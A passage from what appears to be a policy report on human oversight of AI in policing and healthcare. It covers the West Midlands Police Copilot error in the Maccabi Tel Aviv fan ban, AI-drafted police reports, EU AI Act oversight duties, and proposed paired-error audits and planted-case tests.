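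The force also bypassed some of its own checks. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated the case for the Home Secretary. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), he found that some information in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped prepare the report. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Parliament's Home Affairs Committee criticised the advisory group for not challenging the police evidence enough.

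### Confirmation bias

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report. Apart from the invented match, they all concern disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The table shows four of them.

| What the police report said | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers. | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200. |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river. | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently a member of a pro-Palestinian group. |
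| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | An official Dutch report mentions one reported assault on one driver. |
| Several Dutch officers were injured. | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

The Home Affairs Committee says some of the force's claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but it doesn't specify which. People also made mistakes. Guildford later called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption", and Dutch commanders told inspectors they had mentioned that number in connection with a different match, in Paris.

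All seven inaccuracies about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than it was. If the officers had only been careless, some of the mistakes would probably have made it look milder. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, influenced both the content of the force's assessment and how strongly the force argued for a ban. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

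The force had also received intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" before the match. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the force's evidence to the advisory group still focused heavily on the danger from visiting fans. The committee adds that police could have heard other views of those fans by consulting Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban.

Confirmation bias explains the invented match less well. The sentence about West Ham doesn't mention any disorder, so it didn't support the case for a ban. The officers may have thought it too minor to check.

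### How much the false match mattered

The invented match probably had little influence on the original decision to exclude visiting fans. The advisory group made that decision on 16 October, after oral briefings that, according to Cooke, did not include the match. The silver commander's plan had included it since September, when the force still intended to let the fans attend. Police changed their minds only after speaking to Dutch officers on 1 October and reading official Dutch reports.

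The false claims about Amsterdam mattered more. Some were in a letter the gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision. Cooke says that police did not repeat them in the next oral briefing, but that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

The written report came after the group had first decided on the ban. The group's chair said they would use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" on 24 October, eight days after the first decision, and the ban stayed in place. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police, said that this report "underpinned" the decision, but that can be true only of the second discussion. Nobody can say whether an accurate report would have changed the group's decision, since the risk of disorder was real.

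### How the force's account changed

On 1 December 2025 Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the match came from "social media scraping", and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. He says he learned of Copilot's role on 9 January, and he wrote to the committee three days later to apologise.

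The committee found that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". People had disclosed the use of Copilot within the force by 6 January, so his staff should have told him before he gave evidence. If the intelligence manager had recorded the source beside the claim in September, Guildford could have answered the question correctly the first time.

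The IOPC is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member, but has made no findings. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The force suspended its use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March 2026, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief 'absolutely determined' to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026).

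Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate wants chief constables to introduce strict quality checks for intelligence produced with AI, and members of safety advisory groups to declare when they have used AI. In October the IOPC warned that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if their force's AI policy is unclear. The Home Affairs Committee has seen evidence that the Copilot search in the West Midlands was unauthorised, so a rule alone would not necessarily have prevented it.

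### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some police forces in the United States use LLMs to draft ordinary incident reports. Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, launched a product for this called Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and an LLM turns the transcript into a report, with marked gaps for missing details. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text and confirms that it is accurate before submitting it. At launch, Draft One didn't analyse the video, so if an officer saw a knife on a table but nobody mentioned it, the draft would leave it out.

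Background noise can also end up in a report. In Heber City, Utah, which was testing AI report software in late 2025, a draft said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing nearby. Any officer would notice that mistake, but prosecutors in King County, Washington, described a more worrying one in 2024, when they told police not to submit reports written with AI. An otherwise excellent report they had seen mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

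AI report-writing tools are sold mainly as a way for officers to spend less time writing. In a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, AI assistance did not significantly change how long reports took (Adams et al., *No Man's Hand*, 2024). Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no worthwhile time saving in a three-month test, partly because officers had to check the drafts and add what they had seen. Even a large saving could mean that officers were approving drafts without checking them.

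There is less evidence on accuracy. Axon says that in its own blind comparison, reviewers rated the drafts as good as or better than officers' reports on qualities such as completeness, neutrality and coherence. But a coherent report can still be wrong, just as LLMs gave doctors advice that was fluent but mistaken. A better test would compare both kinds of report with the recordings and count the false statements in each.

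### Whether police keep the first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that Draft One did not keep the AI's original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without the original draft, a court may be unable to tell whether the AI or the officer introduced a false statement in the final report. An officer whose testimony contradicts the report could also blame the software, and nobody could check whether that was true.

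Two states passed laws on these reports in 2025:

| | California (SB 524) | Utah (SB 180) |
|---|---|---|
| The report must disclose the use of AI | Yes | Yes |
| The officer must confirm that the report is accurate | Yes | Yes |
| Police must keep the first draft | Yes, for as long as they keep the final report | No |

California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. A reviewer who has the recording, the first draft and the final report can count the AI mistakes the officer corrected, the AI mistakes the officer missed and the mistakes the officer added. Without the draft, the reviewer can't see which mistakes were corrected or tell whether the AI or the officer made the remaining ones, so a police force could not measure how well its officers check the AI's work.

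Police in England and Wales have been more cautious. In June 2026 they paused the use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). Deliberate misuse is another concern. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* describes a criminal investigation into a Derbyshire detective who allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways that would influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, but prosecutors have not charged the detective.

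### Statements that lose their source

A police report normally combines information of very different quality, such as what an officer saw, what a witness said and what someone found online. An LLM can rewrite all of it in the same confident style, so a reader can no longer tell which statements have a source. Asking the AI afterwards may not help because, as Thorne points out, its explanation may be generated text rather than a record of how it reached the answer.

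The problem grows when other people copy the text. A detective may quote an AI-drafted report in a warrant application, and a prosecutor may quote the application in court. Someone who reads the same statement in all three documents may take the repetition as corroboration, which is another form of correlation neglect. The match against West Ham appeared in an email, a plan, a briefing and a report, but all four relied on one search.

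The officer's memory may not be independent of the AI's draft either. If he reads the draft before recalling the incident for himself, he may later remember details that came from the AI. Police could reduce this risk by having him record a short account first, which would also show what he remembered without help. Doctors can similarly write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

Reports could also give a source for each important statement, such as the time in the recording or the name of the witness. Thorne acknowledges that checking every significant claim would use up some of the time that AI saves, so officers could start with the claims most likely to affect a decision, such as who threw whom into the water in Amsterdam. For the rest, a short label like "Copilot, not checked" would warn the next reader, as long as everyone who copies the statement also copies the label.

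## Laws and audits for human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of many of the AI systems that clinicians and police use. Developers must make oversight possible, and the organisations that use the systems must assign it to capable people. The Act's two main articles on oversight include no method for checking whether those people catch the system's mistakes. A hospital could measure this with an audit, but the audit may need more cases than the hospital has.

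### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems and mainly concerns their providers, the organisations that develop or sell them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital or police force that uses it (the "deployer"), or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

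- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or a similar procedure

The Act addresses automation bias only by requiring that overseers be aware of it. That may not be enough, since planted errors lowered doctors' scores in the Lahore trial despite their AI training. A provider might do more for overseers by stating the AI's error rate than by reminding them that automation bias exists. In Vicente and Matute's cell task, students who had read how often the AI was wrong followed fewer of its mistakes than students who had read nothing about its accuracy.

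Article 14 doesn't mention under-reliance. But under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance in the later Kenyan trial, where clinicians often ignored good advice without a good reason.

### Two people checking one face

Remote biometric identification systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. For these systems, Article 14 also forbids anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

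The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A country can therefore remove the second check from police searches, where a wrong identification can lead to an arrest.

Even two separate checks may add less protection than they seem to. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 30% of lookalikes. If their errors were independent, 9% of lookalikes would get past both. But some lookalikes are more convincing than others. If half of them fool each checker 5% of the time and the other half 55% of the time, each checker still accepts 30% overall, but about 15% get past both. That share would probably be higher if the second checker knew the first one's answer, because the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment accepted weaker resemblances after seeing an earlier decision.

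Sharing oversight can also make each person less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to an AI system for hiring, they found that two formally appointed overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. A police force could reduce this risk by having each overseer record a decision and a reason before seeing the other's.

### Duties of hospitals and police forces

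The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to believe it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

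Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be too short for many of the cases in this report. An interval cancer can appear two years after screening, and a hospital that had deleted its logs after six months would be unable to check whether the AI had flagged the cancer and the radiologist had dismissed it. Police arrested Robert Dillon nine months after the incident in the restaurant.

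Article 26 also requires police to get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, when they run a retrospective biometric search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception probably covers the most common kind of search, in which police try to identify an unknown offender from an image.

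Article 26 bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. This rule might not have prevented an arrest like Dillon's, because the police also had a line-up. It doesn't require the additional evidence to be independent of the search, though Detroit's rules at least partly address this.

Police must also document every search in the case file and report on their searches every year, a duty that may prove more useful. In the United States, defendants often never learn that a search led to their arrest, and in Britain Alvi Choudhury learned it only by complaining. A written record would make such cases easier to discover, although access to it would still depend on national law.

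### Which systems the Act covers

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the first group includes medical software that analyses scans to flag or diagnose disease, but not simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, as the wording in Statewatch's *Annex I* shows, and several police uses.

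The European Commission explains how it interprets the list in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The table combines these sources with the dates in the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| System | Status under the Act | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that detects disease on scans | High-risk, if the device needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
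| Emergency patient triage | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Police searches that match recorded images with a face database | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned since February 2025, except for a few serious purposes, which are high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Domestic violence risk scores | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Crime linkage | Outside the list, if it doesn't profile individuals | Not applicable |

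A provider can't avoid these rules just by adding a human reviewer. In the Commission's view, the system's purpose determines its classification, and human oversight is one of the requirements that follow from that classification.

The European Commission calls domestic violence risk assessment a classic example of a police tool for estimating someone's risk of becoming a victim. Yet Spain's VioGén may fall outside the definition of AI because it adds up fixed weights. If so, Article 14 would not protect the women VioGén assesses, even though an officer who accepts too low a score leaves a woman in the same danger whether or not the software counts as AI.

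The high-risk rules probably also wouldn't cover a tool like LATIS, which British analysts use to link crimes. Nor do they seem to cover a general assistant like Copilot when an officer uses it to research football fans, since the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. Yet the fictitious match in the West Midlands report shows that such a tool can influence an important police decision.

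The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for regulated products. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed them, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The same law weakens a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so that organisations now have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate duty to assign competent and trained overseers remains, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

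Many existing systems will have even longer to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a rule that exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the new dates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A police force that buys face search software in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before Article 14 applies.

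The rules for medical AI may change again before they take effect. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 proposal to make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

### Independent review in American law

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software can exempt it from medical device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must display or analyse medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let her independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration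 (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026.

Software that reads X-rays or mammograms fails the first condition, so it remains a device. An LLM that reads written notes and explains its advice to a doctor could qualify for the exemption. But the doctors in the Lahore trial could look up each recommendation in their usual references, and many apparently followed wrong recommendations anyway. The American test concerns whether the clinician can review the advice, and a busy clinician may not do so even when it is possible.

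The FDA also published draft guidance in 2025 on AI in medical devices. Amoei and colleagues say that health agencies consistently call for human oversight but rarely specify where to place it or how to tell whether it works. They cite the FDA draft and guidance from the World Health Organization as examples.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies make flawed algorithms seem safe enough for governments to adopt. If an algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

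The British face searches illustrate his concern. The laboratory had not tested the human check, but the promise of one made it easier to keep using software with a known bias.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

One reply to Green is that people can oversee AI effectively in some settings. The officers in Western Australia reportedly caught all nine wrong alerts by talking to the people concerned. In Sweden, radiologists rejected many of the AI's false alarms while screening found more cancers than before. Green's conclusion applies better to a checker who looks at the same two photographs as the software than to someone who can obtain new information.

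Gaube and colleagues reply that organisations have to design oversight deliberately. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough. They agree with Green that oversight may be impossible in some situations. In their framework, overseers need to receive the right information, notice what matters and interpret it correctly. They also need the skill, authority and willingness to act, and a practical way to intervene in the time available.

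The table groups these requirements under five conditions and compares them with Articles 14 and 26.

| Condition | What the two articles require | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Overseers with competence and training | Passport officers judged lists of similar faces no better than students did. |
| Time | Only "necessary support" | Hospital staff may face 21 to 35 sepsis alerts for each one that precedes sepsis. |
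| Information | Output that overseers can interpret | A Spanish officer can't correct a risk score for a fact that nobody told him. |
| Authority | The power to override and stop the system | Spanish officers may raise a risk level but not lower it. |
| Incentives | Nothing specific | Productivity targets may reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. |

This reply concedes much to Green, since a hospital that can't meet the conditions doesn't have a working safeguard and shouldn't count on one. The main remaining disagreement is about what the hospital must prove before it starts. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who checks what and with which powers. They tried it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found gaps in the arrangements. They didn't test whether overseers then caught more errors, and Green asks for that evidence.

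*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a hospital has appointed and trained an overseer, but finding out how many errors she misses requires an experiment. The AI Act allows for either approach.

### Why an overseer may prefer to agree

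Even a skilled overseer with plenty of time may have reasons not to contradict the AI, including legal liability. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong could make them more lenient toward the radiologist.

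These were individual reactions to short descriptions, without a trial or jury discussion. But a radiologist who expects such a reaction has a reason to follow every warning. In the GEMINI breast screening study, reviewers who followed every warning would have recalled about 121 healthy women for each cancer. An unnecessary recall causes worry and costs money, but it is much less likely than a missed cancer to end in a lawsuit.

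The same pattern gives a radiologist some protection when the AI also missed the cancer. Shared errors may therefore carry the lowest legal risk for her, although they are the errors that she and the AI cannot correct on their own. A hospital could lower her risk when she has good reason to dismiss a warning, such as a shadow that hasn't changed in years, by recording that reason and the AI's false alarm rate.

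Police have different incentives. A detective who rejects a match may lose the only lead, while a wrong match mainly harms the person arrested. British forces got the lower threshold restored by complaining about lost leads.

### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that would measure whether a clinician and an LLM make the same mistakes. Their invented example of 1,000 cases, which appears at the start of this report, shows what the results could look like. A hospital would proceed as follows:

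1. Decide in advance what results would rule out the LLM. It must be accurate enough and share few errors with the clinicians. When they use it, the harm from its own errors must remain manageable and they must keep judging independently.
2. Ask clinicians to record a diagnosis and a treatment plan for each case before they see any AI output.
3. Give the LLM exactly the same information, using a fixed version that doesn't change during the audit.
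4. Compare both answers with a reference standard chosen beforehand, and classify each case as a shared success, a human-only error, a model-only error or a shared error.
5. Check the results separately for different kinds of patients, with a stricter limit on shared errors that could cause serious harm.
6. Repeat the audit with clinicians using the LLM.

The last step is necessary to test whether the clinician would accept the model's corrections and whether she would adopt its mistakes. The earlier steps show only which errors each side could correct. If the shared errors are concentrated in one group of patients, the hospital can limit the LLM to other patients.

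Once the LLM is in use, clinicians would continue to record their own judgment first in every case. When they disagreed with the model, a second clinician would judge the case independently. The hospital would also regularly recount the four outcomes in a sample of cases and run a new audit after any significant update or sign of danger.

An update can make a model more accurate but less useful to clinicians, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy would welcome it. Suppose clinicians make 95 errors per 1,000 cases. An update reduces the model's errors from 75 to 65, but increases the number it shares with the clinicians from 15 to 35. The model can then correct at most 60 of the clinicians' errors, down from 80.

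The proposal is untested, and Amoei and colleagues describe it as conceptual.

### Why 1,000 cases are too few

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject an LLM if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. In their example, independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases, so the limit would be about 0.86%. The LLM passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rate of shared errors lies below this limit. If the interval includes the limit, the audit has too few cases for a decision, and the hospital must add cases or restrict its use of the LLM.

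With so few shared errors, even a good pair will seldom pass. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and an LLM with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The table shows why. Its numbers of shared errors and its last row are this report's own calculations, which reproduce both of their results.

| Cases in the audit | Shared errors expected if independent | Limit | Most shared errors that still pass | Chance of passing |
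|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 8.6 | 2 | 3% |
| 20,000 | 143 | 171 | 145 | 60% |
| 40,000 | 285 | 342 | 305 | 89% |

In the smallest audit, a pair that should produce about seven shared errors passes only if, by chance, it produces two or fewer. Nearly all the other audits of this pair would be inconclusive. A small audit is better at detecting a bad pair. If shared errors were twice as common as independence predicts, an audit of 1,000 cases would almost never pass the LLM and would clearly reject it a little under half the time.

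Few hospitals can establish the correct diagnosis in 40,000 cases, and those that can would have to do it again after each major update to the LLM. Several hospitals could combine their results, but the overlap in errors depends on their patients, their clinicians and the way they use the LLM. A hospital could also choose a looser limit, such as twice as many shared errors as independence predicts. The independent pair would then pass about 43% of audits with 1,000 cases, but some pairs with considerable overlap would pass too.

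Another problem with the strict limit is that two doctors would probably fail it too, because hard cases are hard for everyone. Yet breast screening programmes find more cancers with two readers than with one. In the example, the LLM would fail because even the lower end of its confidence interval is above the limit, but a clinician who could usually tell its good advice from its bad advice would make less than half as many wrong decisions with it as without it. A fairer test would compare the LLM with the best available alternative, such as a second clinician, and the paired counts would still be useful for this.

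### Whether police could run the audit

An auditor has to know the right answer to classify a case, and police often don't know it. Convictions don't reliably show whether a face search found the right person, and unsolved cases have no known answer. If auditors used only solved cases, they might select those in which the search had worked. Police could include cases where DNA or phone records established the suspect's identity without relying on his face, but these cases may differ from the rest.

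VioGén's scores are hard to audit because police protection changes the outcome an auditor would use to judge them. Crime linkage is somewhat easier to audit because DNA can show that one man committed several offences, although offenders who leave DNA may behave differently from those who don't.

Face searches also lack the unaided judgment that the audit starts with, because no officer can compare a photograph with 19 million others from memory. But officers could judge pairs of photographs without knowing which ones the software had matched. Police could use photographs of volunteers with known identities, as the laboratory that tested the British software did. The results would show whether officers and the software accept the same lookalikes. This would test the human check that police rely on, but it wouldn't show how often real searches go wrong.

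### Planted test cases

An organisation can also test overseers during their normal work by planting cases whose answers it already knows. A hospital could insert an old mammogram with a confirmed cancer, and a police force could submit a volunteer's photograph that has no match in the database. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

A test that everyone knows about can overstate how well people perform. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer was rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed only 12%. An annual exam full of difficult cases could therefore make a hospital's oversight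 look much better than it is.

Testing overseers with planted AI errors gives a useful answer with far fewer cases than the paired-error audit. If overseers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 67% to 89%. The test measures how often people accept the AI's mistakes, but someone has to choose which mistakes to plant. As with the warning light for ChatGPT's advice, overseers may find artificial errors easier to spot than the system's own. A better test would reuse real errors from past cases.

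Regular planted cases might also help people stay alert. In the interim results of the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 images with a low risk score. If one in every 500 such images contained a planted cancer, radiologists would see a cancer, real or planted, about once every 450 images. They might look more carefully, but they might also recall more healthy women. None of the studies described here tested this with AI in use, so a programme should measure both effects. It would also need a reliable way to remove each planted case before anyone contacts a patient or arrests a suspect.

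### Monitoring and the power to stop

Routine data can show that people's behaviour has changed without showing whether it has improved. For instance, the American radiologists who came to accept more of the blood clot software's flags may have been right to trust it, or may have been checking less carefully. Amoei and colleagues recommend tracking two figures on cases with a known answer: the rate of shared errors, and the share of clinicians' errors that the model catches. If the first rises or the second falls, the model is complementing clinicians less well, even if its accuracy stays the same.

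Someone must then be able to act. Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to name people who can pause the LLM. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a clinical lead who suspends an AI tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. West Midlands Police suspended Copilot only after the false match had become a national scandal.

A hospital may have the authority to stop an AI system but be unable to work without it. In the Swedish trial, standard double reading took 79% more readings than screening with AI. If a screening programme has cut its staff to match and then finds a fault in the AI, it can't return to two human readers the next day. It would have to postpone screening or let one person read most of the mammograms alone. So before a hospital can use the stop button that Article 14 requires, it needs a plan for working without the AI and enough staff who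 still have the skill to do so.
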